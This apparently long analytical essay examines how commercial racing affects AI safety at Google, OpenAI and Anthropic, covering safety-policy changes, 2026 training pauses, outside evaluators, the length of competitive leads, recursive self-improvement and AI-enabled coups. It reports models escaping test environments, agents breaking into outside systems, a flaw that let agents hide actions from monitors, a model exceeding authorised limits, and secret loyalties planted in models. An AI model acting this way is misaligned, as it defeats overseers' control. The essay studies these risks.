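A company's conduct is harder to interpret than the results of a game, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without its rival. The timing of a change and the company's own explanation can help show whether competition caused it, although a company may find it easier to blame a rival than to admit that it wanted the revenue.

Google is the clearest case. By 2021 it had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in public, but it did not put it on general release. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers would do more harm to Google's reputation than to a start-up's, so Google had to be more conservative. A month later the New York Times described a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and to speed up its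 reviews. Google opened a chatbot called Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that a senior manager had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google that spring. He told the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, taking care not to release something that might cause harm. Microsoft then threatened Google's main business by adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google rushed to respond. Hinton thought the competition might be impossible to stop. But he wrote on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly.

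The case that competition caused this change is strong. Google changed course within weeks of a rival launching ChatGPT, with the same technology and leaders as before. But Google also learned from the launch that millions of people would use a chatbot that made things up, and would mostly put up with it. Its managers could reasonably have decided that they had overestimated the danger. The caution they gave up was about embarrassing or misleading answers, which are a very different risk from losing control of a system.

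### Shorter tests at OpenAI

By 2025, OpenAI had rivals close behind. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

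Both explanations could be true. Automated tests are faster, and a company that releases a series of small improvements has less to check each time than if it released one big improvement. Neither would explain why a tester should have less than a week for the kind of slow exploration that had found problems in GPT-4. But the report relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that OpenAI missed a particular danger because it rushed.

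In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The clause puts in writing a temptation that other companies might feel but not disclose. It could also lead developers to act like the volunteers, who took more risks after a rival did. If every developer adopted the clause, one careless release could let all the others relax their safeguards in turn, each staying slightly safer than the last. Competition would then weaken safety by design, although the clause's existence does not show that OpenAI ever lowered a safeguard because of it.

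### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It removed that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's stated reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself alone while others pressed ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic thus used the argument for letting the safer developer win to justify loosening a restriction it had placed on itself.

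The formal models partly support this reason. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. But that is still a large reduction, and Anthropic knew about its rivals when it made the promise. Its situation had changed by 2026 because its models were approaching the point where keeping the promise might require it to give something up. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, which would have made the old rule hard to apply even without competitors. Competition was probably still a large part of the cause, since the new rule depends on the size of Anthropic's lead.

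### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some work anyway. After discovering that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, it stopped outside tests of the models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the last stage of training for its newest models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after another model reached the internet.

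OpenAI used the September pause to cut off internet access and have teams of AI agents try to break out of their own environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

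These pauses are evidence against the idea that a company in a race can never stop, but they were short. An opinion article in The Financial Express asks what would happen if OpenAI decided that its next model needed six more months of testing while Anthropic and Google continued at full speed. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows what would follow. In Gan's model, with three evenly matched labs, a lab that waits alone for 11 days loses about 1% of what it expects to win, and one that waits for six months loses about 15%. A company might easily accept an 11-day pause to avoid another public accident and still refuse a six-month one.

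Each pause also followed an accident. Repairing a broken test environment protects the company, because another break-in could lead to lawsuits or drive away customers. A harder test would be a pause for a danger that had not yet caused an accident, when the press would have nothing to report if the company carried on.

OpenAI gave up more when it withheld a product. At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests. Shelving it gave rivals an opportunity, so fear of losing ground clearly did not determine OpenAI's decision. But customers who use an AI agent for one job don't want it doing others, and OpenAI would itself have suffered for releasing an agent that did. Tsoy's model predicts caution in just these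 cases, where the harm falls on the firm at fault.

Competition may also have helped to cause the accidents behind the pauses. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is still an allegation, and a company with no rivals could also configure a test environment badly. The accidents at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also had several different technical causes. If the case goes to trial, internal messages may show whether managers knew about the risks and continued because of a deadline.

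### A call to slow down together

On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom" and that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He had previously hoped that Anthropic could start a "race to the top" by building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting companies to compete on safety. He still hopes for this but says more is needed. Employees of leading laboratories made a similar appeal in an open letter.

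Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months more capable agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that every frontier company should admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democracies should then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments should seek a wider agreement that includes China. He said the companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination that the law makes difficult.

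Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within days, though neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The article adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, while Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that the company asking everyone to slow down was in the lead. Other critics call the proposal a cartel.

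A leader has an obvious interest in keeping its rivals behind it. It also has more freedom to be careful, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a larger lead allows more safety. Either motive could have produced the essay, so the essay isn't evidence for one over the other. Altman's support is more informative because, on Karpf's account, his company was losing, and the leader's closest rival should have objected if pacing simply protected the leader.

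Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The companies could therefore publicly support a general slowdown knowing that nobody was about to force one.

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how large the risk is depends on how developers build AI, which matters even more when many developers can build it. He proposes principles for a law and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the principles in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees,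 a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace in general. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove the reason Anthropic gave in February for not binding itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's pledge to admit outside evaluators was the part of his essay that a company could carry out alone. It prompted Altman to promise the same day that OpenAI would match it, much as one volunteer's choice of Safe made the other more likely to switch to Safe.

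Anthropic began first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The description of METR's access is Anthropic's own, and it will be more informative once METR has said what it was able to see.

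OpenAI followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. The arrangement gives them more access than an ordinary pre-release test would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. METR will search OpenAI's largest training run of its kind for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed.

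OpenAI's new safety program falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

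Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI remove confidential information from what Apollo publishes, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the partners are well chosen, but concludes that it does not meet the September commitment. He adds that Goodfire's share of the work looks a lot like a contract to help OpenAI.

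OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

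Altman matched Amodei's promise so quickly that rivalry seems to have been the cause. It is much less clear that rivalry caused the programme. In its announcement, OpenAI tied the evaluations to its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. By November it also faced a federal investigation and a series of embarrassing disclosures. Any of these might have persuaded OpenAI to let in outside evaluators even if Anthropic had done nothing.

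### The White House accord

The AI Responsibility Accord is the closest thing the American companies have to a common rule. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed it on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the one-page accord commits each company to internal controls on dangerous abilities and unauthorised access, an internal team to check the controls, and an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent directors reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

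An agreement among rivals should make these measures easier to adopt, because each company knows that the others will bear similar burdens. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. It does not seem to cover the rest of the industry. It also sets no limit on speed, which in Gan's model would cancel part of the benefit.

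The accord was given deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum standards for their controls and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

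Competition explains little about why the companies signed the voluntary agreement. They signed it at the White House after a summer of accidents, while other officials were investigating them and some politicians wanted binding laws. Signing may have looked like the easiest way to avoid something stricter. Competition will matter more when the deadlines arrive, because a company that hires a demanding auditor cannot be sure that its competitors will do the same.

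### Does safety win customers?

Amodei's race to the top assumes that careful companies can prosper, and Anthropic's results show that they can at least survive. Karpf notes that Anthropic had been profitable for two straight quarters and was beating OpenAI. Its reputation for safety may have helped it win business from banks or hospitals, which have a lot to lose from a faulty system. But customers may just like how well Claude writes software. Without a comparable company that sells an equally good model but cares less about safety, nobody can tell how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its caution.

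There is better evidence that companies fear losing their reputation. That fear kept Google from releasing its chatbot until a rival had released one. When Google unveiled Bard in February 2023, an advertisement showed it giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Investors were reacting to a rushed product, but many also worried that Google was behind, which gives a company a reason to rush its next release even more.

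Reputation puts the most pressure on companies over what outsiders can see. Everyone can see a wrong answer in an advertisement or a promise to admit evaluators, and OpenAI matched such a promise within hours. Only specialists and former employees complained about whether those evaluators can read internal messages. A customer choosing between two chatbots is unlikely to know how either company tests the models it uses only internally.

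## How much power would the first developer gain?

Companies race because they expect the winner to gain something the others won't. In Gan's model, the extra prize is commercial, worth three times an ordinary AI business. Other writers think it could be far larger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to achieve complete world domination. Whether a company or an underground group develops powerful AI first would matter far more if the winner gained that kind of advantage than if it gained a few months of higher sales.

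Bostrom, like Bengio, thought the first developer's power would depend mainly on how quickly AI went from human level to far beyond it. If this took days, one project would probably finish before any rival had started, but if it took decades, several would probably advance together. Even a large lead may not bring domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. It had few bombs at first and little desire for another war.

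A developer with a small lead might widen it by using its AI to speed up its own research, by spending its revenue on more compute than rivals can afford, or by using dangerous capabilities before anyone else has them or can defend against them.

### How long do leads last now?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. New leaders now arrive faster but improve on their predecessors by less, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

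These figures are for individual models, and a company can follow one leading model with another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. ProPakistani reported that Epoch had ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160, while the table in Epoch's study of leads has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

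The scores also provide a rough estimate of leads in time. The best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. At that rate, 0.3 points is about a week of progress, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 155.1, was a little less than five months behind OpenAI's best model.

The leading AI companies were still close together in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a coding test, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2, 53.9% to 51.4%. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and the model put OpenAI second on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models.

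All these scores are for models that outsiders can test. If Kokotajlo is right that companies have new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them, one company could have built a long lead that the public ranking doesn't show.

### Could automated research make a lead grow?

Leads are short partly because ideas spread. Researchers publish papers, change employers and found new companies, and a rival who knows that something is possible can often reproduce it. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would know the ideas and be able to take them to other companies. If AI also made research four times as fast, a seven-week lead would equal 28 weeks of work at the old pace.

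Faster research doesn't necessarily become a runaway process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still get slower and slower if good ideas became hard enough to find.

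Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms affect how easy it is to find the next improvement, and usually make it harder, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Economists describe the strength of each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

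*s* + *ab* > 1,

where *s* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of improvement, *a* is the effect of algorithms on AI's capability, and *b* is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. The sum is the total percentage by which improvement speeds up when algorithms get 1% better. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* by itself has been well below 1.

The same threshold determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose two developers have equal compute, keep their discoveries secret and progress in the same way, but one is three months behind. At the start, each is improving its algorithms at a rate that would make them 2.7 times as efficient in a year. That is close to the average since 2019, based on the 700-fold gain in seven years that Cunningham and colleagues report on one simple measure. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's algorithms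 are than the follower's.

| Value of *s* + *ab* | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 19% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 56% | 300% |

The follower stays three months behind. This lag matters less over time below the threshold and more above it, where the leader ends up with algorithms four times as efficient as the follower's. With a value of 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after two years, so some shortage would have to end the acceleration before then.

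Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI would pass the threshold if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From published reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising lately. These gains compound, so if the best score rose by 16 points in a year, research would become about four times as productive at 9% a point and more than nine times as productive at 15%.

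Neither figure is precise. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Engineers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a reason to measure AI's effect on engineers' work as well as ask them about it.

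Anthropic has published some of the evidence for a feedback loop. *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, which is speeding up its work. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable. Anthropic has a commercial interest in telling customers that Claude does valuable research, although the claim also invites regulation.

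Bottlenecks could prevent a runaway loop. AI may write code quickly but choose poor research questions, and even a fast researcher has to wait for chips to run experiments. Training data or compute might also run short. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, and that companies will get more waste and repetition as they assign more agents and chips to a problem. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become extremely good at the narrow optimisation problems in AI research without improving as much at other work. Its owner would then gain much less power than its large lead on research benchmarks would suggest.

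Even a runaway loop of AI self-improvement may not be confined to one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers who share some of their improvements, and together they can pass the threshold for such a loop when none of them would alone. All of them would then accelerate, and the leader's advantage would depend on what it had kept private. The model also implies that outsiders might miss the start, because feedback can pass the threshold before progress visibly speeds up.

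### Money and early access

A company with the best model can earn more from it and spend the money on chips. But investors also fund companies that are behind, and Google can pay for data centres out of its advertising revenue. A moderate advantage in compute also gives a fairly short lead. If algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year, the formula for catching up with the frontier implies that twice as much compute as a rival gives a lead of ln 2/ln 6 of a year, or less than five months. Ten times as much gives a lead of about 15 months.

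Even a much shorter lead could matter if it gives the developer early access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The developer has the full model before any of them, and seven weeks might be more than enough time to attack a rival's computers if it wanted to.

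A short lead can also help defenders. A company could let software makers use its model to find and fix their security flaws before criminals obtain a similar one. That may take criminals six to eight months, which is how far open-weight models trail the frontier. This would be a benefit of having a responsible company first, and it wouldn't require the company to dominate anyone.

### Ruling without helpers

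A developer that could take over a state from within could gain political power without defeating the world's armies. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the regime falls. AI that could do their jobs would let a leader act without persuading them.

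Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace human staff, who may also feel loyal to the law or their colleagues, with AI that is loyal to him alone. Someone who helps to train a model could give it a secret loyalty, which tests might miss and which would be present in every office that used the model. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues worry about concentration of power within a project as well as between projects, because three executives could control everything a company builds even if it has many competitors.

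The argument depends on AI that can replace people in security forces and ministries, which today's models can't do. The AI would also have to obey the plotters reliably, because anyone who handed an army to a system they couldn't control might put the system in power instead of themselves. Better methods of control would therefore make an accidental takeover by AI less likely, but a deliberate takeover by people easier.

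Short leads provide some protection. If several companies have AI of similar quality, governments, courts and the public can use one company's models to check another's for hidden behaviour. Anyone plotting to misuse AI would also face opponents with comparable tools, whereas a developer with a decisive advantage would not.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards meant mostly to bring more people back into the decision. AI developers would write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several outside parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

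Using several suppliers involves a trade-off. Suppose each has a 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its model. A government that bought everything from one supplier would face a 5% chance that its entire system was compromised. If it divided the work among three, the chance that at least one model was compromised would rise to about 14%, but the chance that a majority were would fall to 0.7%. Dividing the work helps only if the other models can stop the disloyal one and the suppliers' risks of disloyalty are independent.

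### Who would find a coup easiest?

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview by Wiblin (2025), discusses three routes to seizing power: a coup that subverts an existing military, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on them. Company executives, hidden groups and governments are not equally well placed to take these routes.

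| | Company executives | Hidden group | Government leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best AI | Before anyone else | Copied or stolen, with little compute to run it | By contract or by force of law |
| Most plausible route | Secret loyalties in AI that armies and ministries use | Its own forces, if it could build them unnoticed | Existing armed forces, or gradual removal of checks |
| Main obstacles | Staff, rivals, auditors and the state | Police, and a lack of money, chips and customers | Courts, legislatures, voters and soldiers |

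An underground group is badly placed to take any of these routes. No ministry would knowingly buy its software, and it would struggle to build thousands of military drones unnoticed. A summary of Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* lists the most likely plotters as leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, all of whom already hold positions of trust.

A company's executives are far more able than a terrorist cell to take over a country, so the usual ranking changes when the concern is concentration of power. A secret state programme may be the worst case, since it would combine the best AI with an army and hide both from voters. Executives may still be less likely to attempt a takeover than an extremist with the same chance, because most are already rich and respected and have a lot to lose from a failed coup.

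### What can a board do?

A leading company's board can dismiss its chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's board had unusual freedom to do so, because it governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission. On 17 November it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, which the crisis put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. An outside law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct hadn't required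 his removal. It also found that the dispute had not been about the safety of OpenAI's products.

Given the law firm's conclusion, the case is weak evidence about how a board would respond to a dangerous model, but much better evidence about who held power. Although the directors had the legal right to decide, the staff and the largest investor could make their decision worthless by leaving with everything that made the company valuable.

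OpenAI's employees restrained the board in 2023, and they could restrain an executive in the same way if they thought he was planning something terrible. If Davidson and colleagues are right, their power may not last. If AI did most of OpenAI's research, a threat by 700 people to resign would be less effective, and a chief executive who controlled the AI and the data centres could let them leave. The board might also struggle to remove him.

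Investors have influence too, but in 2023 they used it to restore the chief executive and protect the company's value. They have good reason to oppose a coup or an accident that would make their shares worthless, but less reason to object if an executive quietly makes the company, and so them, more powerful.

### What can courts do?

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had donated money to support. He wanted up to $150 billion in damages, Sam Altman's removal and a reversal of the company's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims.

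The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury never considered whether Musk's accusations were true. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim was still undecided. The case therefore has not settled whether a company may legally give up the public mission on which its founders raised money.

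The lawsuit does show how slowly courts restrain a company. Musk sued over events from earlier years, and the verdict came two years after he filed. That may be fast enough to compensate a donor, but it is far too slow to stop a company that could turn a lead of several months into lasting power. Musk also had a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to dismiss the suit as attempted sabotage.

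California's attorney general achieved more by negotiating. OpenAI restructured in 2025 only after months of tense discussions, and agreed to keep the for-profit company under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation (SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026)). The foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at the time. The agreement preserved the kind of formal control the board had in 2023, but the foundation may be reluctant to use it because so much of its wealth is in the company.

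### What can the state do?

The US government can do much more to a company than a board or a private plaintiff can. Early in 2026 it used that power against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work.

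The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

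The court's majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to block tasks the military considered necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

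The general worry is reasonable, because a supplier that can secretly shape the behaviour of military AI could plant the sort of hidden loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe. But Anthropic, the company the state was restraining, had stated its two limits openly during contract negotiations. Those limits would have restrained state power by making it harder for a government to watch its citizens or fight without human soldiers.

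Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations made a related objection in a court filing on 20 October. They called the process a sham and warned that any company that fell out of favour could be treated the same way. They also thought developers would avoid adding safeguards that the Pentagon might dislike. By late November the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one.

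The dispute also shows a weakness in the advice to buy from several suppliers. Having several suppliers keeps a government from depending on one company, but it also lets the government drop a supplier that refuses and keep those that agree. Two limits on surveillance and weapons would hold only if the other companies insisted on them too.

The government's action did not stop Anthropic from developing AI. Eight months after the designation, the company released a model that beat its rivals on many benchmarks, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Pentagon had taken away a customer, which is a serious penalty for an ordinary supplier but a minor one for a company close to a decisive advantage. To stop such a company, a government would have to seize its data centres or cut off their electricity. It could do that only if it recognised the danger in time and its leaders wanted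 to stop the company rather than share its power.

### Does it matter who is first?

The argument for letting a company go first assumes that it matters greatly who builds powerful AI first. Suppose that a company and a hidden group would both eventually build it unless stopped, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% from the company's AI and 50% from the group's, the figures used before. If the first to build it gains a decisive advantage, it can stop the other from finishing. The total risk is then 10% if the company is first and 50% if the group is.

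If neither developer gains such an advantage, the second finishes soon after the first and the world faces both risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, whichever developer finishes first.

Let *d* be the chance that the first developer gains a decisive advantage. Having the company first then lowers the total risk by

*d* × (*u* − *c*).

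This is 40 percentage points if *d* is 100%, but only 4 points if *d* is 10%. The calculation leaves out the help a company could give defenders during a short lead, which would make it somewhat more valuable for the company to be first. It also leaves out the possibility that neither developer succeeds, in which case a ban could do far more than changing which developer is first.

Nobody can estimate *d* with much confidence. Leads of seven weeks between models and a few months between companies suggest that it is low for now. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is below the threshold, though rising. An advance inside one company could push it past the threshold before outsiders noticed. The premise is therefore weak for AI in 2026 but could become much stronger within a few years.

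In this calculation, the company protects the world from the hidden group by gaining enough power to stop anyone else from building powerful AI. That would make the calculation less comforting, because the company's executives could use the same power against a government, a court or their own board. The 10% assigned to the company would have to include the chance that they do.

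## Who should control frontier AI?

The choice between a dominant company and an underground group leaves out most of the arrangements that people have proposed. Five of them cover the main possibilities:

- Several companies compete, but common rules limit the risks they take or the speed at which they advance.
- A government merges the leading companies, or takes them over, to create one national project.
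- Many countries own and run a project together.
- Private companies develop AI, and investors and governments anywhere in the world can buy shares in them.
- Developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can run them.

Governments could combine some of these arrangements, for example by opening several companies to foreign investors and making them all obey the same rules. Under any arrangement, developers may rush to beat one another, thieves may steal the best model, and the people in charge may become too powerful. Governments and companies also have to accept the arrangement before powerful AI arrives. The choice also affects an underground group's prospects, because such a group would most likely steal or download its model.

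### Would one Western project be safer?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would change if all the companies in the United States and allied countries combined their work on AGI. Forethought expressed limited confidence in the note's methods and conclusions.

A merger would remove the race between Western companies, but Forethought doubts that this would help as much as it seems to. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition also has some benefits, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible. They also have a reason to build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

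Pooling all the West's chips in one state project might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to disrupt the project by blockading Taiwan. A large state project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and pooling adds six months to its lead. If China's response wins back eight months, the lead shrinks to seven. Even a longer lead might go unused, since a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it hard to pause.

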